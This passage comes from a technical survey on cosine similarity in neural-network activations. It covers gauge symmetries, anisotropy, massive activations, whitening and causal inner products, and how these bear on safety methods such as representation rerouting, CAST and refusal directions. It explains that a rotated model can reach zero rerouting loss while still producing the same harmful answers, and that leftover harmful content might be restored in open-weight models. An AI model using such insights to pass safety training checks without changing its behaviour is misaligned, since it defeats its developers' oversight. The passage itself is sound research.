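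Cosines between label vectors are more useful for some other classifiers. A sigmoid classifier decides separately whether each label applies, and Nielsen and Grivas show that the pairwise cosines determine which combinations of labels it can produce. A softmax classifier ranks labels against each other, so the possible rankings depend on the cosines between all *differences* of unembeddings. With the unembeddings (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.5, 0.5), the third token's score is always the average of the other two, so it can never be the single highest. Replacing (0.5, 0.5) with (2, 2) leaves all three pairwise cosines unchanged, but the third token now scores highest for the last activation (1, 1), with 4 against 1 for each of the others.

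These results discredit a common way of comparing tokens, but they do not apply to the safety methods in the previous section. Representation rerouting, COSMIC and CAST compare activations, and shifting the unembeddings does not change the activations.

### The same predictions with different neighbours

In *Gauge Freedom and Metric Dependence in Neural Representation Spaces*, Cain (2026) trained a two-layer network on Digits, a set of small images of handwritten numerals, and a small convolutional network on CIFAR-10, a set of photographs in ten classes. Cain then multiplied each network's hidden activations by an invertible matrix and its final classifier's weights by the inverse of that matrix. Each network's predictions stayed the same for every image, but the cosine between two activations changed by an average of 0.133 on Digits and 0.050 on CIFAR-10.

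Cain also compared each image's ten nearest neighbours by cosine before and after the change, and reports that about 28% of them changed on Digits, with a nearly identical overlap on CIFAR-10. The 28% figure is too high because it is 1 minus the Jaccard overlap, which is the number of shared neighbours divided by the number of distinct neighbours across both lists. An overlap of 0.72 between two lists of ten means they share about 8.4 neighbours, so roughly 16% changed.

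Stronger stretching had a larger effect, and pure rotation had no effect. When the matrix stretched one direction 20 times as much as another, the average change in cosine on CIFAR-10 was 0.08, and about 37% of images got a different closest neighbour.

The effect is moderate. Its size is the useful result, because algebra already guarantees that the predictions stay the same. Both networks are small, and the CIFAR-10 network classified only 68% of images correctly. Cain notes that the residual connections and normalisation in transformers may restrict which changes are possible.

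### Training with vectors of length 1

Bouhsine (2026), in *In Defense of Cosine Similarity*, replies to Steck and colleagues that the problem comes from the training, not the cosine. If training forces every item vector to have length 1, stretching an axis would break that constraint, so D should no longer be free. Rescaling the vectors after training does not help, because the stretching has already changed their directions. PulseAugur, an automated news service, reports that Bouhsine later withdrew the preprint, but the objection is natural and deserves an answer.

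The proof has a gap. The item vectors (1, 1)/√2 and (1, −1)/√2 both have length 1. Multiplying their first coordinates by √1.5 and their second by √0.5 keeps both lengths at 1, because (1.5 + 0.5)/2 = 1, but raises the cosine from 0 to 0.5.

With enough items in varied directions, no diagonal matrix D can change the cosines while keeping every item vector at length 1. But D can be any invertible matrix, because it and its inverse cancel in the product ABᵀ. Keeping 1,000 item vectors at length 1 imposes 1,000 conditions, while a symmetric matrix in 50 dimensions has 50 × 51/2 = 1,275 free entries. In a model the size of Steck and colleagues' simulation, many choices of D would therefore change some of the cosines while keeping every item vector at length 1 and every prediction the same.

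The objection is much stronger for models whose output is a cosine. CLIP, for example, learns to match images with captions by the cosine between their vectors, so any transformation that changes those cosines also changes the output. Language models do not output cosines, but they do normalise their activations during training as well as afterwards.

### What a transformer allows

This normalisation removes most of the freedom in the residual stream. Llama and similar models use RMS normalisation, which divides an activation by its length, apart from a constant factor. Suppose we stretch the first axis threefold, as before, and consider the activations (1, 1) and (1, 0). Normalisation gives (1, 1)/√2 and (1, 0) without the stretch, and (3, 1)/√10 and (1, 0) with it. If we then divide the next layer's first weight by three to undo the stretch, that layer in effect receives (1, 1)/√10 and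 (1/3, 0). These are too short by factors of about 2.2 and 3, respectively. No fixed set of weights can correct both, because the error depends on the activation.

A rotation avoids the problem because it doesn't change the length of any vector. In *SliceGPT*, Ashkboos, Gennari do Nascimento and colleagues (2024) prove that you can rotate the residual stream of any transformer with RMS normalisation without changing the model's output. They multiply the token embeddings and every matrix that writes to the stream by an orthogonal matrix Q (a rotation, possibly combined with a reflection), and every matrix that reads from the stream, including the unembedding, by Qᵀ. This rotates every activation in the stream. Normalisation preserves the rotation, and each matrix that reads from the stream undoes it.

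The learned scale factors that follow normalisation would break the invariance, so engineers first fold them into the neighbouring weights, as *QuaRot* (2024) explains. Both papers use the invariance to reduce the computing resources needed to run real language models.

A rotation preserves every length and inner product, and therefore every cosine. The only other obvious way to change the activations without changing the outputs is to multiply the whole residual stream by one number. Normalisation divides that number out, apart from the effect of a tiny constant added for numerical stability. This scaling also preserves cosines, but it changes distances. A model with activations ten times as long can have the same outputs, so the radius of a norm ball means little until we know how long the activations are.

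Older transformers often use LayerNorm, which also subtracts the average of the coordinates. *Output-aware Residual Stream Pruning for Large Language Models* (2026) notes that this subtraction treats the direction (1, 1, …, 1) differently from others. Adding the same number to every coordinate doesn't change what a layer receives, but it can change cosines a lot. For example, the activations (1, −1, 0) and (1, 1, −2) are perpendicular, so their cosine is 0. Adding 10 to every coordinate gives (11, 9, 10) and (11, 11, 8), whose cosine is about 0.99. Researchers can remove this ambiguity by subtracting the average of each activation's coordinates before computing the cosine.

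Much more freedom remains inside the attention heads, which bring in information from other tokens. A head computes a query vector for one token and a key vector for another, and their inner product determines how much attention the first token pays to the second. If we multiply the first coordinate of every key by 3 and divide the first coordinate of every query by 3, all these inner products stay the same. The cosine between the keys (1, 1) and (1, −1), however, rises from 0 to 0.8.

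*Symmetry in Neural Network Parameter Spaces* (2025) gives the general rule that any invertible matrix can replace this stretch. Wang and Wang (2026), in *Complete Characterization of Gauge Symmetries in Transformer Architectures*, find that the value vectors, which carry the information a head passes on, can be changed in the same way. In Llama and Qwen models, the way position is encoded restricts the changes that can be made to queries and keys, but not those to values.

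| Vectors | Changes that leave every output the same | Are the cosines fixed? |
|---|---|---|
| Residual stream with RMS normalisation | rotations, reflections, one common scale | yes |
| Residual stream with LayerNorm | also the same number added to every coordinate | only after subtracting each vector's average |
| Layer inputs, after the learned scale factors | a separate factor for each coordinate | no |
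| Attention values | any invertible matrix | no |
| Unembeddings | one vector added to all of them | no |

The fixed cosines in the first row are between activations of one model. Representation rerouting compares activations from two copies of a model, and rotating only one copy can change the cosines between them. If we rotate each pair of coordinates in one copy by 90 degrees, so that (3, 4) becomes (−4, 3), and adjust that copy's weights to match, every activation becomes perpendicular to its counterpart in the other copy. The rerouting loss on harmful text is then zero, but the rotated model still writes exactly the same harmful answers.

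Training is very unlikely to produce this result, because the loss on retained text would penalise such a rotation heavily and LoRA adapters make changes too limited to carry it out. But a cosine of zero between two models is not in itself evidence that they behave differently.

### How much the outputs determine

A quantity can carry information about the function even if it can vary while the function stays fixed, so the remaining premise is too strong. A temperature reading depends on whether the scale is Celsius or Fahrenheit, but readings from a single thermometer still show which day was warmer. Nielsen, Marconato and colleagues, in *When Does Closeness in Distribution Imply Representational Similarity?* (2025), start from a more defensible principle, that a measure of similarity between representations should not change under transformations that leave a model's output probabilities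 unchanged. A measure that fails this requirement may still be informative within one model if training tends to produce useful coordinates.

CAST's threshold separated harmful prompts from harmless ones, even on prompts that weren't used to choose it. This is some evidence that its score carried information about content in that model. A result like this is evidence only about the model and layer tested.

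Another reply comes from identifiability theory, which studies how far a model's outputs determine its internal vectors. Its main result here is a theorem by Roeder and colleagues, which Nielsen, Marconato and colleagues (2026), in *Logit Distance Bounds Representational Similarity*, restate. Suppose that two models have last activations of the same dimension m and give every token the same probability after every text. Let f(x) and f′(x) be their last activations, and let g(y) and g′(y) be the unembeddings of token y minus that of a fixed reference token. The logarithm of the odds between y and the reference is f(x)·g(y), so

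f(x)·g(y) = f′(x)·g′(y)

for every text and token. Now choose m tokens whose vectors g(y) are linearly independent, and put these vectors into the columns of a matrix L. Put the matching vectors g′(y) into L′. Then Lᵀf(x) = L′ᵀf′(x), and therefore

f(x) = A f′(x), with A = (Lᵀ)⁻¹L′ᵀ.

The matrix A is the same for every text, and it is invertible if the activations span the whole space. The outputs then determine the last activations up to an invertible linear map. A linear probe w that reads a concept from f therefore has an exact counterpart, Aᵀw, that reads it from f′. The theorem alone does not guarantee that cosines stay the same, because A could stretch some directions more than others.

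In transformers with RMS normalisation, the two arguments together imply that models with identical outputs should have identical cosines between their last residual-stream activations. Before the learned scale factors are applied, the normalised last activations of both models have the same length, so the linear map between them must preserve the length of every activation the models can produce. If those activations are varied enough, only a rotation or reflection can do that, and both preserve cosines. In 4,096 dimensions, "varied enough" means about 8.4 million activations in general position, and a model can process far more texts than that. The cosine at this point in the network therefore depends only on the function the model computes, so the second premise of the sceptical argument is false here.

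No comparable theorem covers the middle layers, where most safety methods operate. Two models can reach the same probabilities through different intermediate steps.

The theorem also requires the two models to assign identical probabilities, which separately trained models practically never do. Researchers usually measure the gap between two sets of probabilities with the KL divergence. Nielsen, Marconato and colleagues showed in 2025 that this divergence can be arbitrarily small even when no linear map brings the two models' activations close together. Tokens with almost no probability hardly affect the KL divergence, but changing their probabilities can require large changes in the geometry of the activations.

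The 2026 paper therefore uses the logit distance, the root mean square difference between the two models' scores after centring. If d is this distance, then

average correlation ≥ 1 − d²/(mμ).

The correlation is 1 when one model's activations are a linear function of the other's, and μ is the smallest variance of the scores along any of their m directions. A small KL divergence implies a small d only under strict conditions. If no token has a probability below τ, then d² is at most 4(log τ)²/τ times the KL divergence. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, τ is at most 0.00001, so the multiplier is at least 53 million, which makes the guarantee useless in practice.

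Nielsen and colleagues demonstrated this problem in image classifiers. They trained student models to imitate a teacher, either by minimising the KL divergence or by matching the scores. On CIFAR-100, a set of photographs in 100 classes, the KL students and score-matching students were about equally accurate (48% and 49%), but their average correlation with the teacher's activations was 0.52 for KL and 0.77 for score matching. On a set of bird images, the teacher's activations also represented attributes such as crest colour. The KL students classified the birds well, but linear probes on their activations identified the attributes only slightly more often than chance (about 3%). With the better of the two score-matching methods, probe accuracy was 17 percentage points below the teacher's. Similar answers are therefore not reliable evidence that a safety probe or cosine threshold will still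 work when copied to a distilled model.

### Which safety methods the argument affects

Steck and colleagues' objection does not apply directly to representation rerouting as Zou and colleagues tested it. The method compares residual-stream activations, and the models they used, Llama-3 and Mistral, have RMS normalisation, so rescaling individual axes of the residual stream would change the model. The objection also does not apply directly to COSMIC on models with this normalisation. Cosines also suit the residual stream because they ignore length, which normalisation mostly removes.

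*Size Doesn't Matter* indirectly supports that last point. It concerns sparse autoencoders, which break activations down into many features and usually score each feature by an inner product. A long activation raises all the scores at once, so features that fit it poorly get selected. The paper replaced the inner product with a learned blend of cosine similarity and length. Training could have turned this blend back into the inner product, but it never did.

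CAST is a partial exception because it applies a squashing function to each coordinate separately, so its score can change under a rotation that leaves every output the same. The effect is greater for large coordinates, because the function barely alters small ones. This matters little in practice as long as CAST uses its threshold only on the model for which it was chosen.

When the cosines between vectors can change without changing the model's outputs, as with unembeddings and attention values, researchers have to justify their choice of coordinates or use a method that doesn't depend on it. Cain suggests whitening, which gives the activations equal variance in every direction. Steck and colleagues suggest comparing the model's predictions instead. In their recommender system, this means computing the cosine between two users' rows of XABᵀ, which contain their predicted scores for every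 item and do not depend on D.

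## Dominant directions and what a high cosine shows

Even within one model with fixed coordinates, a high cosine can be weak evidence that two activations represent similar content, because activations rarely spread evenly around the origin. They may all be shifted far from it in a similar direction, or they may vary much more along a few directions than along the others. Researchers call both patterns anisotropy. In both cases, a few directions can determine almost all of the cosine.

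The activations (10, 1) and (10, −1) have an inner product of 99 and each have length √101, so their cosine is 0.98. They agree only in the first coordinate, and if every activation in the model has a 10 there, that agreement doesn't distinguish this pair from any other. Subtracting their mean, (10, 0), leaves (0, 1) and (0, −1), which have a cosine of −1. Subtracting the mean of just two vectors always leaves exact opposites, so in practice the mean has to come from many activations.

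Suppose each activation is a shared vector m plus an individual part of typical length s, and the individual parts are unrelated to m and to each other. The cosine between two activations is then typically about ‖m‖²/(‖m‖² + s²). If m is twice as long as the individual parts, the cosine is about 0.8, even though the individual parts are unrelated.

A low cosine, on the other hand, can be far from chance. If one vector of length 1 lies along the first axis and another is picked at random, their cosine is the second vector's first coordinate. The squares of that vector's d coordinates add up to 1, so each square averages 1/d, and the cosine has a standard deviation of 1/√d. In 4,096 dimensions that is 1/64, or about 0.016, as given in the first section. A cosine of 0.2 between two concept directions is therefore almost 13 standard deviations from zero if every direction was equally likely,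 though anisotropy makes that condition doubtful.

### A few coordinates can decide the result

*How Contextual are Contextualized Word Representations?* (Ethayarajh, 2019) measured anisotropy in the early language models ELMo, BERT and GPT-2. For each layer, Ethayarajh sampled 1,000 random word occurrences and averaged the cosines between their vectors. The average for GPT-2 was about 0.6 in layers 2 to 8 and almost 1 in the last layer.

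Such a baseline can reverse the meaning of a result. If random words have an average cosine of 0.99, and occurrences of the same word have an average cosine of 0.95, then those occurrences are less similar to each other than random words are. Ethayarajh subtracted each layer's baseline from the measured similarities. After this correction, words from the same GPT-2 sentence were no more similar than random words. Subtracting the baseline does not show which part of the vectors produced the high cosines.

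*All Bark and No Bite* (Timkey and van Schijndel, 2021) traced high cosines to individual coordinates. The cosine of vectors u and v is a sum in which coordinate i contributes uᵢvᵢ/(‖u‖‖v‖), so Timkey and van Schijndel averaged each coordinate's contribution over 500,000 random pairs of tokens from Wikipedia. The vectors in the transformers they tested had 768 coordinates. In layers 10 and 11 of XLNet, a single coordinate supplied at least 99% of the average cosine. In GPT-2's last layer, three coordinates supplied 97%. In two older models that store one fixed vector per word, no coordinate supplied more than about 11%.

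A coordinate with a large constant value would raise every cosine equally without changing the ranking of pairs. To test this, Timkey and van Schijndel removed the top coordinates and measured how much of the variance in the original cosines the new ones explained. With one coordinate removed, the new cosines explained 3% of the variance in XLNet's last layer and 5% in BERT's layer 11. In GPT-2's last layer, they explained 82% with one coordinate removed and 23% with three removed. The dominant coordinates therefore determined which pairs looked similar, as well as how similar pairs looked on average.

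They also set each coordinate to zero and measured the change in the output probabilities. In the final layers of GPT-2 and XLNet, the coordinates that dominated the cosine had almost no effect on the predictions, though the mismatch was milder in BERT. Across the models, the dominant coordinates responded strongly to full stops and to the first position in the text, so a cosine could mostly reflect punctuation and position.

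### Massive activations

Sun, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Massive Activations in Large Language Models*, found a more extreme pattern in newer models. In one layer of LLaMA2-7B, the largest coordinate had an absolute value of 2,622, while the median was 0.2. Such values occurred in only two of the 4,096 coordinates, and only at the first token and the first full stop or line break. They appeared abruptly in layer 2 and stayed nearly constant until layer 30.

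Suppose the vectors for two tokens both have the values 2,500 and −1,500 in the same two of their 4,096 coordinates, and their other coordinates are unrelated numbers of size about 1. The two large values contribute 8.5 million to each vector's squared length, and all the others contribute about 4,000. The cosine between the vectors is therefore about 0.9995, regardless of what the tokens mean.

Unlike the dominant coordinates in GPT-2, these values strongly affect the model's performance. When Sun and colleagues set four of them to zero, LLaMA2-7B's average accuracy on five tests fell from 69% to 37%. When they instead replaced each of the four with its average over many texts, accuracy did not change. The values work as constants and carry almost no information about the text, so a coordinate can be essential to a model's behaviour and still be useless for comparing the contents of texts.

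Leaving out the first token does not always solve the problem, because in Mistral-7B massive activations also occur at punctuation and at words such as "and" and "of". Representation rerouting could hardly lower the cosine at such a token without changing the massive values. Sun and colleagues also distinguish massive activations from outlier features, which are coordinates with fairly large values at many tokens. The two groups did not overlap in the two LLaMA2 models they checked.

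*A Refined Analysis of Massive Activations in LLMs* (2025) describes massive activations in Gemma-3 that exceed the maximum of a common 16-bit number format, about 65,500, and so become infinities. Mao, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Massive Activation Gating Channel in Large Language Models*, trace massive activations to one feed-forward layer, where a single input coordinate, whose position is fixed for each model, controls whether they appear.

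### Frequent words

The same cosine can also mean different things for different words. In *Problems with Cosine as a Measure of Embedding Similarity*, Zhou, Ethayarajh and colleagues (2022) compared cosines from BERT with human judgements. One dataset had 5,423 usable sentence pairs that used a word with either the same meaning or different meanings. Cosines were lower for frequent words in both groups, even after they controlled for the number of meanings a word has. When they counted every cosine above 0.8 as "same meaning", the threshold selected only 25% of the most frequent tenth of the examples, while humans judged 54% of them to have the same meaning.

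Zhou and colleagues suggest a geometric explanation. For each of 39,621 words, they computed the smallest ball that contained ten of its activations, and more frequent words had larger balls (a correlation of 0.62). A ball of radius r whose centre lies at distance R from the origin covers an angle of 2·arcsin(r/R), so activations in a larger ball can differ more in direction. Their formal argument covers only two dimensions, and it does not explain why a frequent word has lower cosines with itself.

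On a second dataset, where people rated similarity from 1 to 10, adding word frequency to the cosine raised the explained variance in their ratings only from 44.3% to 44.6%. A fixed cosine threshold is still risky if, for example, the harmful prompts contain rarer words than the harmless ones.

### When cosine is the best choice

In *Anisotropy Decides Cosine vs. Rank Metrics for Text Embeddings*, Parupudi (2026) tested whether these problems make another measure preferable to cosine similarity. The study compared 19 similarity measures on 19 models and seven datasets of sentence pairs, with human labels for similarity, paraphrase or logical inference. Each measure's score was the rank correlation between its similarities and the labels.

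Parupudi's diagnostic is the share of total variance in the single coordinate that varies most. This share was above 1% in nine of the 19 models. On the other ten, where variance was more evenly spread, cosine's average score was 0.602, and the best alternative scored only 0.001 higher. On the nine uneven models, cosine averaged 0.324, and the best alternative scored 0.055 higher. One measure gave most of that gain by replacing each coordinate with its rank within the vector before comparing, so that a value of 180 counts only as the largest coordinate, however far it exceeds the second largest.

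| Model | Average cosine of random pairs | Largest coordinate's share of variance |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 0.996 | 41.1% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.572 | 15.0% |
| Mistral-7B | 0.466 | 3.2% |
| Multilingual BERT | 0.445 | 0.5% |
| E5-large | 0.696 | 0.2% |
| all-mpnet-base | 0.016 | 0.3% |

A high average cosine is not the main problem. Random pairs have a higher average cosine in E5-large, a model trained to compare texts, than in Mistral-7B, yet E5-large is among the models for which cosine was nearly impossible to beat. A common offset shifts all cosines together, but a coordinate with very high variance can change their order.

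To test the cause, Parupudi removed the ten directions of greatest variance from every model. On the uneven models, cosine's score rose from 0.324 to 0.417 and the alternatives lost 87% of their advantage. Removing ten random directions reduced that advantage by only 10%. On the evenly spread models, removing the top ten directions lowered cosine's score by 0.014, presumably because those directions contained useful information.

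Developers had trained most of the evenly spread models to compare texts. Safety methods usually work on ordinary language models, most of which were uneven. However, agreement with human labels on short sentences is only indirect evidence about refusal or deception. Even with the best alternative, the uneven models agreed with those labels far less than the others did.

### Subtracting the mean and standardising

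The simplest correction is to average the activations over a large sample of texts and subtract that average from each activation, which removes the common offset. This assumes that whatever all the sampled texts share is irrelevant to the comparison, so the choice of sample matters. If every sampled text is a harmful request, the subtraction also removes whatever harmful requests have in common.

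Timkey and van Schijndel compared cosine similarity with human similarity ratings for 4,577 pairs of words. Subtracting the mean improved the match in most models, but not in the last layers of GPT-2 and XLNet, where one to three coordinates still had very large variance.

Standardising also divides each coordinate by its standard deviation. Of the corrections tested, it was the most successful, improving agreement with humans in nearly all layers except the early layers of BERT. Agreement in the last layers, which had been poor, became as good as in the middle layers or better. The last layers still contained information about word meaning, but a few coordinates had dominated the cosine and obscured it.

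Standardising assumes that every coordinate should have equal weight, and therefore that the coordinates are meaningful. As the previous section explained, rotating the residual stream does not change what a transformer with RMS normalisation computes, but it can change the cosines after standardising. If two coordinates have equal variance and are strongly correlated, standardising does not change the angles between activations in their plane. After a 45-degree rotation, one coordinate has high variance and the other low variance, so standardising does change those angles.

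### Whitening and the Mahalanobis inner product

Whitening avoids this dependence on the axes. Let μ be the mean of the activations and Σ their covariance matrix, which holds the variance of each coordinate and the covariance of each pair. The whitened activation is

w = Σ^(−½)(h − μ).

Whitened data have variance 1 in every direction and no correlations. The inner product of two whitened activations is

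(h − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (h′ − μ),

which is the Mahalanobis inner product of their deviations from the mean. If the variances are 100 and 1 with no correlation, the deviations (10, 1) and (10, −1) become (1, 1) and (1, −1), and their cosine falls from 0.98 to 0.

An invertible linear change of coordinates A turns Σ into AΣAᵀ, and A then cancels out of the formula. The stretching described in the previous section therefore does not change whitened cosines. However, whitened cosines depend on the texts used to estimate μ and Σ, and they assume that a change of one standard deviation is equally important in every direction.

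Under that assumption, whitening can amplify noise. In Cain's experiment on handwritten digits, the variances along the principal directions ranged from about 0.015 to 36.6, so whitening stretched the lowest-variance direction about 49 times as much as the highest. For example, the deviations (5, 0.1) and (5, −0.1) differ only slightly. If the variances along their two coordinates are 36.6 and 0.015, their cosine falls from 0.999 before whitening to 0.01 afterwards. This reveals a real difference if the second coordinate contains a faint signal, but if it contains only noise, the original cosine was correct and whitening has hidden the similarity.

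The evidence on whitening is mixed. *WhiteningBERT* (2021) proposed it for sentence vectors after earlier work had found it useful for matching words across languages and for image search. *Whitening Not Recommended for Classification Tasks in LLMs* (2024) found that whitening's effect on sentence similarity varied from model to model, and advises against it for classification. The paper conjectures that whitening helps only models that haven't been fine-tuned. This fits Parupudi's finding that removing the top directions helped models with unevenly spread vectors and slightly harmed those with evenly spread ones.

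Whitening can still expose a misleading result. *Compositional Generalization Requires Linear, Orthogonal Representations in Vision Embedding Models* (2026) gives a hypothetical example in which a sum of separate concept parts appears to explain the vectors well only because one direction dominates the variance. After whitening, the sum explains only 0.509 of the variance.

Whitening also needs a lot of data. With 500 prompts in 4,096 dimensions, the sample covariance has no inverse. A researcher could whiten only the directions in which the prompts vary. But if the covariance is estimated from the same 500 prompts and their activations are linearly independent, every pair of whitened activations has a cosine of exactly −1/499, so the cosines no longer show which prompts were similar. Estimating Σ from a much larger set of texts or adding a constant to all the variances before inverting avoids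 this.

Larger samples reduce these distortions but don't eliminate them. *Whitening Inverts the Hierarchy* (2026) reports that the lengths of 5,000 whitened random vectors in 768 dimensions have a standard deviation of 0.649, below the theoretical value of 0.707. The paper therefore compares each result with one from artificial data that has the same covariance and went through the same procedure.

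### The causal inner product

Park and colleagues define a causal inner product as one under which the directions of causally separable concepts are perpendicular. Two concepts are causally separable if each can vary freely while the other stays fixed. English–French and male–female are separable, because "king", "queen", "roi" and "reine" cover all four combinations, but English–French and English–Russian are not.

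Finding such an inner product directly would require the directions of a very large number of concepts, so Park and colleagues assume that if a token is drawn uniformly at random from the vocabulary, its values on any two separable concepts are uncorrelated. For example, knowing that a random word is French should not help in guessing whether it refers to a man or a woman.

Suppose that d separable concepts have directions that span the space, and let G be the matrix with these directions as columns, each scaled to length 1 under the inner product xᵀMy. Perpendicularity then means GᵀMG = I, so M⁻¹ = GGᵀ. The assumption about random tokens adds that GᵀCov(γ)⁻¹G is a diagonal matrix D, where Cov(γ) is the covariance of the unembeddings. Nothing determines the d numbers on the diagonal of D. Park and colleagues set them all to 1, which gives

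⟨x, y⟩ = xᵀ Cov(γ)⁻¹ y.

This is a Mahalanobis inner product for differences between unembeddings. Suppose Cov(γ) has rows (2, 1) and (1, 1), so its inverse has rows (1, −1) and (−1, 2). The concept directions (1, 0) and (1, 1) have an ordinary cosine of 0.71, but they are perpendicular under the new inner product.

The same matrix turns a direction that measures a concept into one that changes it. Adding a vector s to the last activation changes the log-odds for a concept with direction g by s·g. Adding s = (1, 0) changes the log-odds of both concepts by 1, while adding s = M(1, 0) = (1, −1) changes the first by 1 and the second by 0. This is the main attraction of the approach, since a steering vector for one concept should not affect separable concepts.

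Besides the arbitrary choice of D, the approach assumes that the vocabulary is a suitable sample, in which a rare token counts as much as "the". It also applies only at the end of the network, where the unembeddings act. Activations need the opposite scaling, which uses Cov(γ) instead of its inverse. The squared length of a step λ is then λᵀCov(γ)λ, the variance across the vocabulary of the changes in token scores that the step causes. *Toward a Flexible Framework for Linear Representation Hypothesis Using Maximum Likelihood Estimation* (2025) uses this scaling alongside the ordinary one. *The Lattice Representation Hypothesis of Large Language Models* (2026) bases its account of concepts on the causal inner product.

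Park and colleagues report evidence from LLaMA-2 that the causal inner product respects semantic structure, but finding perpendicular directions is weak evidence in high dimensions. A follow-up by Park et al., *The Geometry of Categorical and Hierarchical Concepts in Large Language Models*, extended the framework to more than 900 concepts from a dictionary database. In *Intricacies of Feature Geometry in Large Language Models*, Golechha, Bushnaq and colleagues replied in 2025 that the follow-up's findings of perpendicular directions are trivially true in high-dimensional spaces, and that similar results arise at random. Whitening makes such results more likely because it spreads the vectors over all available dimensions, where unrelated directions have cosines close to zero. A convincing test would show that separable pairs are closer to perpendicular than other pairs are.

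### Cosine as a sum of shared meanings

Timkey and van Schijndel's breakdown of a cosine into coordinates can also support the use of cosine similarity. In *Revisiting Cosine Similarity via Normalized ICA-transformed Embeddings*, Yamagiwa, Oyama and Shimodaira (2024) whiten word vectors and then rotate them by independent component analysis (ICA), which looks for axes whose values are as statistically independent as possible. The words with the highest values on an axis often share a topic, so the axis can be interpreted. Once each vector is scaled to length 1, the cosine between two words is the sum of the products of their values on each axis, and each product measures how much of that axis's meaning the words share.

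The cosine between "ultraviolet" and "light" in 300-dimensional GloVe vectors is 0.485. An axis for spectra contributes 0.296 of this, and one for chemistry contributes 0.030. "Light" also has a high value on an axis for boxing, presumably from the names of weight classes, but "ultraviolet" does not, so that axis adds only 0.014. Rotating the vectors onto these axes leaves the total unchanged, but before the rotation the contributions are spread over many axes with no clear meaning.

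One axis contributes most of this cosine, as one coordinate did in XLNet. But the spectrum axis has high values for a few related words, whereas XLNet's coordinate was large for nearly all tokens. Yamagiwa and colleagues also found more than 100 matching axes across GloVe and four transformers, so the axes are not peculiar to one model. However, their argument supports cosine computed after centring and whitening, which add assumptions, and their worked examples are single words.

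### Reading a cosine between two safety directions

Suppose a paper reports a cosine of 0.2 between a "deception" direction and a "refusal" direction in Mistral-7B, both computed as differences between average activations. The offset shared by all activations cancels in each difference, so it cannot have produced the 0.2, but high-variance directions could have, because chance differences between groups of prompts lie mostly along them.

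The 0.016 baseline therefore understates how large a cosine can arise by chance here. For random deviations from the mean, the standard deviation of the cosine is roughly 1/√k, where k, the effective number of dimensions, is the squared total variance divided by the sum of the squared variances along the principal directions. Parupudi reports that k for Mistral-7B is 0.4% of its 4,096 dimensions, or about 16. The standard deviation is then about 0.25, so two meaningless differences could easily have a cosine of 0.2. Parupudi measured k on the last tokens of short sentences, and it would differ for other layers and prompts.

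Two directions can have a much higher cosine if they share a comparison group. If a researcher subtracts the same neutral average b from a deception average a₁ and a refusal average a₂, both differences contain −b. For example, if a₁ = (1, 0, 0), a₂ = (0, 1, 0) and b = (0, 0, 1), the three averages are perpendicular, but the differences (1, 0, −1) and (0, 1, −1) have a cosine of 0.5. Using separate neutral prompts for each direction would remove much of this effect, although the two neutral averages may still be similar.

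The cosine is even harder to interpret if one vector is a probe and the other a steering vector, because comparing them requires a choice of inner product, as Yao and colleagues prove. In the two-concept example above, (1, 0) measures the first concept and (1, −1) changes only that concept. These directions belong to the same concept, but their cosine is 0.71, the same as the cosine between the measuring directions of the two separable concepts.

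## Zero cosine, independence and the shape of a safety concept

Researchers often treat two concepts as independent if their directions are perpendicular. But "independent" can mean several things, and a cosine of zero guarantees few of them. Suppose an activation is h = a·u + b·v, where u and v are the directions of two concepts, and a and b are how strongly each concept is present. People who call the concepts "orthogonal" may mean any of the following:

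1. The directions are geometrically perpendicular, so u·v = 0.
2. The concepts are statistically independent, so knowing a does not help to predict b in the texts the model processes.
3. The concepts are separately readable, so a fixed linear formula recovers a from h whatever b is, and another recovers b.
4. The concepts are causally independent, so changing b leaves the effect of a on later layers as it was.

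### Small cases

Perpendicular concepts need not be statistically independent. Suppose two concepts have directions u = (1, 0) and v = (0, 1), and a model produces only activations like (1, 1), (2, 2) and (3, 3). The directions are perpendicular, but each activation's component along u always equals its component along v.

Two features can be read separately even if their directions are not perpendicular. Suppose their values are a and b, and their directions are u = (1, 0) and v = (0.8, 0.6), which have a cosine of 0.8. The activation is then au + bv = (a + 0.8b, 0.6b). Its inner product with the readout (1, −4/3) is a + 0.8b − 0.8b, which is exactly a. The readout (0, 5/3) recovers b in the same way. This works because the readout for a is perpendicular to v, although u is not.

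The high cosine makes the readout more sensitive to noise. The vector (1, −4/3) has length 5/3, so equal random noise in both coordinates causes an error 5/3 times as large as it would if the directions were perpendicular. At a cosine of 0.99, the factor would be about 7.

Causal independence can fail even when the directions are perpendicular and both concepts are perfectly readable. Suppose a unit in a later layer computes ReLU(a + b − 1), where a and b are the values of the two concepts. If both are 0.6, the output is 0.2. Removing b leaves a at 0.6, but the output falls to zero because 0.6 − 1 is negative. This interaction is visible only at some values. With a = 3 and b = 1, removing b lowers the output by exactly 1, as it would if the unit just added the two concepts.

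### What a zero cosine leaves in the vector

In representation rerouting, the cosine compares an activation's old and new values instead of two concepts. The quarter turn described earlier, which changes (3, 4) into (−4, 3), makes this cosine zero for every input. But the turn loses no information, because reversing it restores the original activation. A probe with weights (1, 0) outputs 3 before the turn and −4 after it, but a new probe with weights (0, 1) outputs 3 again.

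An activation can also reach a cosine of zero by losing its content. Suppose all harmful activations have the form (x, y, 0), and training moves them all to (0, 0, 5). No probe could then recover x or y. The rerouting loss on harmful text is zero both in this case and after the quarter turn, so we can't conclude from a low loss that training erased anything.

The quarter turn could still stop the harmful answer. If the later layers keep their old weights, they receive −4 where they used to receive 3 and may be unable to use content that is still in the vector. A defender can reply that this is all the method needs, because Zou and colleagues set out to disrupt the process that writes harmful text, and someone who attacks only through prompts cannot give the model a new readout.

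That reply seems right for a model that attackers can reach only through text, as long as no prompt gets the model to use the same content in another way. It is less reassuring for a model with public weights, because restoring access to remaining content may take less retraining than teaching it again. Neither the objection nor the reply is an experimental finding. New probes trained on rerouted activations would help show how much content remains.

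### Refusal as a cone of directions

Refusal is a useful test of whether one direction can represent a safety concept. Arditi and colleagues (2024) suggested that a single direction determines whether a language model refuses a request. Wollschläger, Elstner and colleagues challenged this in *The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models* (2025). They counted a direction as a refusal direction if strengthening it makes refusals steadily more likely and suppressing it makes refusals of harmful requests less likely without changing how the model handles harmless ones.

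They searched for whole families of such directions, which they call concept cones. If b₁, …, b_N are perpendicular vectors of length 1, the cone contains every sum

λ₁b₁ + λ₂b₂ + … + λ_N b_N,

where no weight λ is negative and at least one is positive. With the vectors (1, 0) and (0, 1), the cone is a quarter of the plane. It contains (3, 4) but not (−3, 4). Negative weights are not allowed because they could work against refusal.

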